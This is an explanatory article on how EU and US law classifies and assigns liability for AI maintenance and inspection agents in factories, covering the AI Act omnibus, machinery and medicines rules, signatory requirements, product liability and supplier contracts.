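Maintenance and inspection agents usually become high-risk only if they are safety components. The EU narrowed that term in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the omnibus is formally called, a component qualifies if it meets either of two tests:

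- purpose: its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property
- failure: its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property

A system that serves only non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience, user assistance or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception does not cover property, so on a literal reading, a quality control agent stays outside the definition even if its failure could wreck a machine, as long as nobody could get hurt.

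The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the tests. They date from May, before the omnibus amendment, but the amendment repeats much of their wording. A provider sets the purpose through its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so advertising an agent as preventing accidents brings it under the purpose test. An agent advertised only as raising uptime can still fall under the failure test, which depends on what happens when the software goes wrong. Missed detections, drift and late outputs count as failures. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss does not count.

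The guidelines list detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function where neglecting that maintenance could injure someone. They explicitly exclude quality control of non-safety features.

An agent that is a safety component is high-risk only if it also belongs to a product that certain EU safety laws cover and that needs an outside body's assessment, or if it serves critical infrastructure. According to the guidelines, selling the agent as an add-on or a remote service makes no difference. The table applies these rules to some typical agents.

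| Agent | Likely position | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts repairs for the cooling pump, with a separate heater interlock | Ordinary software | A missed fault stops production, but the interlock protects people |
| Rejects scratched housings | Ordinary software | The defect has nothing to do with safety |
| Rejects housings with cracks that could expose live wiring | Probably ordinary software | The agent is not a component of the housing |
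| Warns that a lift's brake is worn | High-risk | Neglecting the brake could injure passengers, and lifts need outside assessment |
| Stops a robot when a person enters its cell | Safety component under machinery law | Its purpose is to prevent injury |

If the inspection agent passes the cracked housing, a customer could be electrocuted. The agent still falls outside the AI Act's definition of a safety component, because the definition covers components of a product and an inspection station is not part of the product it inspects. The manufacturer is responsible for the housing under product safety law, but nobody has to show that the agent itself meets the AI Act's requirements.

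The pump agent's legal position depends on the interlock. If the plant let the agent schedule the interlock's tests, the agent would be deciding when to maintain a safety-related part, which is close to the Commission's example of a safety function. Keeping those tests out of the agent's control therefore helps the plant legally and reduces the risk.

Euronews (2026) reported that manufacturers welcomed the narrower definition, and that opinions differ on whether the omnibus is "smart course-correction or quiet deregulation". For maintenance agents, the new definition changes less than either description suggests, because it keeps the failure test and the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way in May.

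### Critical infrastructure

The AI Act has a separate category for safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the category covers only operators that a member state has designated as critical. Two water companies could therefore run the same agent under different rules if only one of them has been designated.

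The draft treats an agent that detects worn parts as a safety component if skipping the maintenance could directly endanger the infrastructure and people or property. It excludes two predictive maintenance systems from this category. One forecasts maintenance needs for roads, and the Commission considers it a precaution among several safeguards. The other analyses data from gas pipelines but does not control safety functions, and the existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

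These examples can be reconciled by asking what protects people if the forecast is wrong. The guidelines tell readers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A gas company with independent pressure protection can treat its maintenance agent as ordinary software. If it removed an inspection or a protective device because the agent seemed reliable, it would have a weaker case for treating the agent that way, even though the agent had not changed.

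The draft includes some agents that only observe and excludes others. It excludes robots that patrol a heating plant on fixed routes and only detect problems, but includes AI pressure sensors in drinking-water networks. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists another included example, a system that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or shutdown procedures. Operators of such systems presumably rely on the readings immediately, whereas a wrong maintenance forecast usually leaves time to catch the fault some other way.

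The category also leaves out some dangerous sites. The entry for gas does not cover oil refining and storage, so an agent at a European tank farm like the one that burned at Deer Park would not be high-risk under this category. Factories are not on the list either, however hazardous their processes.

A provider whose system falls in the category can still argue that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document that reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

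### Machinery moves to its own regulation

Most factory agents that qualify as safety components will be part of a machine. The omnibus moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

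| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The omnibus, including the new definition of a safety component |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive of 2006 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for critical infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for products such as lifts, and the latest date for the delegated acts on machinery |

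The Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the January date in a paper on the omnibus, whose machinery provisions also apply in Northern Ireland.

The argument for the transfer is that it avoids duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a machine with AI in a safety role could have fallen under two regulations at once. *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the certification company Intertek, says this could have led to overlapping assessment routes and duplicated documentation. Parliament had wanted to move every product sector, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the final text moved only machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, notes that the change was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

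The Machinery Regulation begins to apply in January 2027, but the detailed AI requirements are not due until August 2028, about 18 months later. Intertek warns manufacturers not to treat this gap as a reason to wait. The transfer did not create most of the gap, because the AI Act's own rules for products also start only in August 2028. Because of the transfer, however, the AI Act's requirements will not apply to machines in the meantime if the Commission misses its deadline.

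Before then, from January, the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A *Joint industry position* had asked the Commission to postpone this requirement by at least 24 months. The regulation's wording leaves room for argument about whether it covers models that learned during development but no longer change once installed, such as many fault classifiers.

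The omnibus leaves a less obvious gap in the rules for plants that use the machines. It requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list omits the article on deployers, which requires competent human oversight and notice to workers, and the one on cooperation between suppliers. Workplace safety law covers some of these duties but does not mention AI agents. The Commission could close part of the gap in the delegated acts, though the Machinery Regulation mainly applies to companies that make and sell machines.

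If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those rules. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. For an agent, it is hard to say whether a new language model counts as a significant change. A provider would struggle to call the design unchanged if the new model dismisses alarms that the old one passed to a planner.

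### Medicines draw the line at the type of model

The AI Act regulates an agent according to its purpose and the consequences of its failure. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice rules for medicines. The draft is stricter than the AI Act and also classifies AI by how it works.

The draft covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. It allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications. They may be used elsewhere if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

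In a plant that fills vials, a fixed neural network could therefore inspect the glass for cracks. A language-model agent could summarise past faults on the filling line for an investigator, but it could not decide that a batch with an unexplained temperature reading is fit for patients.

A permitted model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer has to measure its human inspectors first. The test data must be independent of the training data, which rules out the shuffled recordings used for many published accuracy figures on bearings. The model should return "undecided" when its confidence is low. After release, the manufacturer must check whether new inputs still resemble the test data.

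Industry's main objection is that the draft excludes whole technologies instead of weighing the risk of each use. The objection has some merit, because a deterministic model that misses one kind of crack will miss it every time, while a language model might be useful if an independent test checked each of its conclusions. However, determinism lets an inspector repeat a test and get the same result, and it lets engineers reproduce a failure. Neither is assured with a hosted language model, which may change without a change of name.

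The exclusion seems justified for batch release, given the evidence about agents so far. Manufacturers lose less from it than it may appear, because the draft leaves room for agents in the preparatory work, where they save the most time. The draft is not itself binding, and manufacturers will have to follow whatever wording the Commission finally adopts.

### Where a named person must sign

An AI model cannot release a medicine in the EU, however accurate it is, because the medicines directive requires a Qualified Person, someone with specified training and experience, to certify every batch. Other sectors have similar rules, but they differ in what the person must decide and how much the signature covers.

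Aviation has the closest parallel to a maintenance agent's work. Under EU Regulation 1321/2014, an aircraft can return to service only after authorised certifying staff have issued a release certificate. They must verify that the maintenance was carried out properly, and they must know of nothing that would endanger flight safety. The certificate must record any ordered work that remains undone.

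Under the same regulation, certifying staff decide whether a defect seriously endangers the flight and which repairs can wait, unless an approved list already sets out the defects with which an aircraft may fly. An airline's agent can gather the history of a worn pump and suggest a repair date, but it cannot decide whether the repair can wait. The approved list is a useful model for factories because engineers settle in advance which faults may wait and for how long.

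US aviation law places a similar duty on individuals. Under 14 CFR 43.9, the maintenance record must carry the signature and certificate number of the person who approves the work. The signature covers only the work performed, so it does not make a mechanic answerable for the whole aircraft.

Chemical plants have more freedom over who decides. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes with large quantities of hazardous chemicals. Its section on mechanical integrity covers pumps, pressure vessels, relief systems and interlocks. For every inspection and test, the employer must record the date, the equipment, the result and the name of the person who did it. Test intervals must follow the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice. An agent that extended the interval between interlock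 tests from one year to three to save production time could therefore put the employer in breach, even if nothing went wrong.

The standard also limits deferred repairs. When equipment is outside its acceptable limits, the employer must correct the problem before further use, or in a safe and timely manner while taking the steps needed to operate safely. A low predicted chance of failure does not satisfy this rule on its own.

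Management of change is the part of the rule most likely to apply when a plant installs an agent. Before changing a covered process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. Letting an agent adjust a pump's speed would normally need such a review. A later update to the agent's language model might also need one if it changes how the agent behaves. The rule requires a procedure for authorising changes but does not specify who must authorise them.

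OSHA's standard exempts flammable liquids in atmospheric storage tanks. After the Deer Park fire, the CSB recommended removing that exemption.

ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard, is the least strict of these rules. Clause 8.6 of the 2015 edition requires evidence that a product meets its acceptance criteria and a record traceable to whoever authorised its release. It does not prohibit automatic release, so a plant could let software pass each housing under a rule that the quality manager has approved, and record the manager as the person who authorised the release. This works for a fixed cut-off because the manager knows in advance what the rule will do. It is much less convincing for an agent that weighs the evidence afresh each time. ISO planned a new edition for 2026, so the wording that applies to a plant may depend on which edition its certificate covers.

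| Rule | What a person must do | Room for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU medicines law | A Qualified Person certifies each batch | Can prepare evidence |
| EU aircraft maintenance | Certifying staff release the aircraft and decide which defects may wait | Can prepare evidence and suggest dates |
| US process safety | Whoever tests equipment is named; the employer sets the authorisation for changes | Can plan work within approved limits |
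| ISO 9001:2015 | Someone authorises release, and records identify them | Can apply an approved release rule |

Besides requiring a named signatory, the aviation and medicines rules require that person to be trained and give them the authority to refuse. Approval needs both to catch errors. But the rules can't guarantee that the signatory will give each decision enough attention, and a certifying engineer with 300 forms to sign would have the same problem as the planner with 300 proposals.

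### A postponed repair that injures a worker

Outside these sectors, responsibility often becomes clear only after someone gets hurt. Suppose the housing plant is in the EU and buys a hosted maintenance agent in January 2027. The agent runs on another company's language model, and a systems integrator connects it to the plant's databases. In June, the agent proposes postponing the cooling pump's repair, and a planner approves. In August, the pump fails. The interlock should switch off the heaters, but its flow switch has stuck and its yearly test is four months overdue. Water trapped in a mould turns to steam, a hose bursts, and a technician suffers burns.

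The plant answers first because it employs the technician. The EU's framework directive on workplace safety, 89/391/EEC, makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of work, even when they hire outside experts. Directive 2009/104/EC requires them to keep work equipment safe through adequate maintenance. Following the agent's recommendation is therefore a poor defence, and the overdue test is a breach that would be hard to excuse with or without an agent.

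How the injured technician is compensated depends on national law. In many countries, statutory accident insurance pays regardless of fault and largely protects the employer from being sued. Lawsuits then tend to target the companies that supplied the equipment, sometimes because the insurer wants to recover what it paid.

The revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products that enter the EU market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product whether it runs in a machine or in the cloud. The 1985 directive still applies to products that entered the market earlier, and lawyers have long disagreed over whether it covers standalone software. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI liability directive.

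Under the new directive, the technician must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the supplier was careless. The four companies are in different positions.

The plant is liable as an employer. It could also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent, for instance by retraining it for a task the supplier had not foreseen.

The integrator mainly provides a service, so a claimant usually has to show that it was at fault under national law. That changes if the integrator sells the whole system under its own name, because it then becomes the manufacturer.

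The agent's supplier is the manufacturer of the software and the most natural party to hold liable. It remains responsible for defects introduced after the sale by updates under its control, and for failing to provide updates needed for safety.

The model's developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. The developer will probably argue that its general-purpose model was never meant to decide when pumps need repair, and that the supplier chose to use it for this.

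The decision records would show which of these positions matters most.

| What investigators find | Most exposed, apart from the employer | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read a neighbouring pump's sensor because someone had linked the wrong record | Integrator | The plant tested and accepted the connection |
| An update had removed a check for missing readings | Agent supplier | The agent was still as safe as users could expect |
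| The model invented a normal reading | Agent supplier, perhaps also the model developer | The instructions told the plant to verify readings |
| The plant had given the agent wider permissions than the instructions allowed | Possibly nobody | The supplier need not prepare for every misuse |

The hardest question is what makes an agent defective. A forecasting tool that misses one fault in 100 may be working as designed. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. A supplier could cite its published error rate. The technician could answer that the supplier knew busy planners approve most proposals, and that the agent should have refused to postpone work on a pump whose interlock was overdue for testing. Courts have yet to decide how much weight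 to give a warning in the manual when planners' inattention was predictable.

The technician would struggle to prove a defect inside a language model, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

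An agent's classification also affects liability. If a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court presumes that it is defective. A high-risk agent without proper logs or human oversight could trigger this presumption. An agent that counts as ordinary software has no such requirements under the AI Act, so its supplier avoids both the paperwork and the legal risk of breaching them.

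The planner's approval does not release the supplier from liability. If a defect and another person's mistake together caused the injury, the supplier still owes the technician full compensation, though it may try to recover a share from others. The approval matters more if the agent's proposal was reasonable and the planner ignored a warning attached to it, because the product may then not have been defective.

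### What contracts can settle

Contracts cannot take away the technician's rights under the directive, but they determine how the companies divide the costs. They matter most for losses that the directive leaves out. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the plant cannot use it to recover the cost of the pump, the moulds or the lost production.

Software suppliers often limit their liability to one year's fees. Suppose the agent costs €60,000 a year and a pump failure costs the plant €200,000 in repairs and lost production. Even if the supplier was entirely at fault, the plant would recover at most €60,000, or 30% of its loss. Before signing, a plant that lets the agent postpone repairs should compare the liability cap with the cost of a failure, then negotiate a higher cap or insure the difference.

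The AI Act regulates some of these contracts directly. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Since the omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so a provider that builds on an open language model still needs a written agreement with the model's developer.

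A plant can also become a provider without meaning to. If it gives an ordinary agent a purpose that makes the agent high-risk, such as deciding when a lift's brakes need replacing, the plant assumes the provider's duties. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A plant that overlooks this restriction could have to show that an agent is safe without the information it needs to do so.

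For ordinary agents, the plant has to negotiate these terms itself. The most useful are probably advance notice of model changes, access to the full logs after an accident, and a list of the decisions the supplier considers the agent suitable for. If the supplier refuses to include postponing repairs on that list, the plant learns before anyone gets hurt that the supplier won't vouch for the agent in those decisions.
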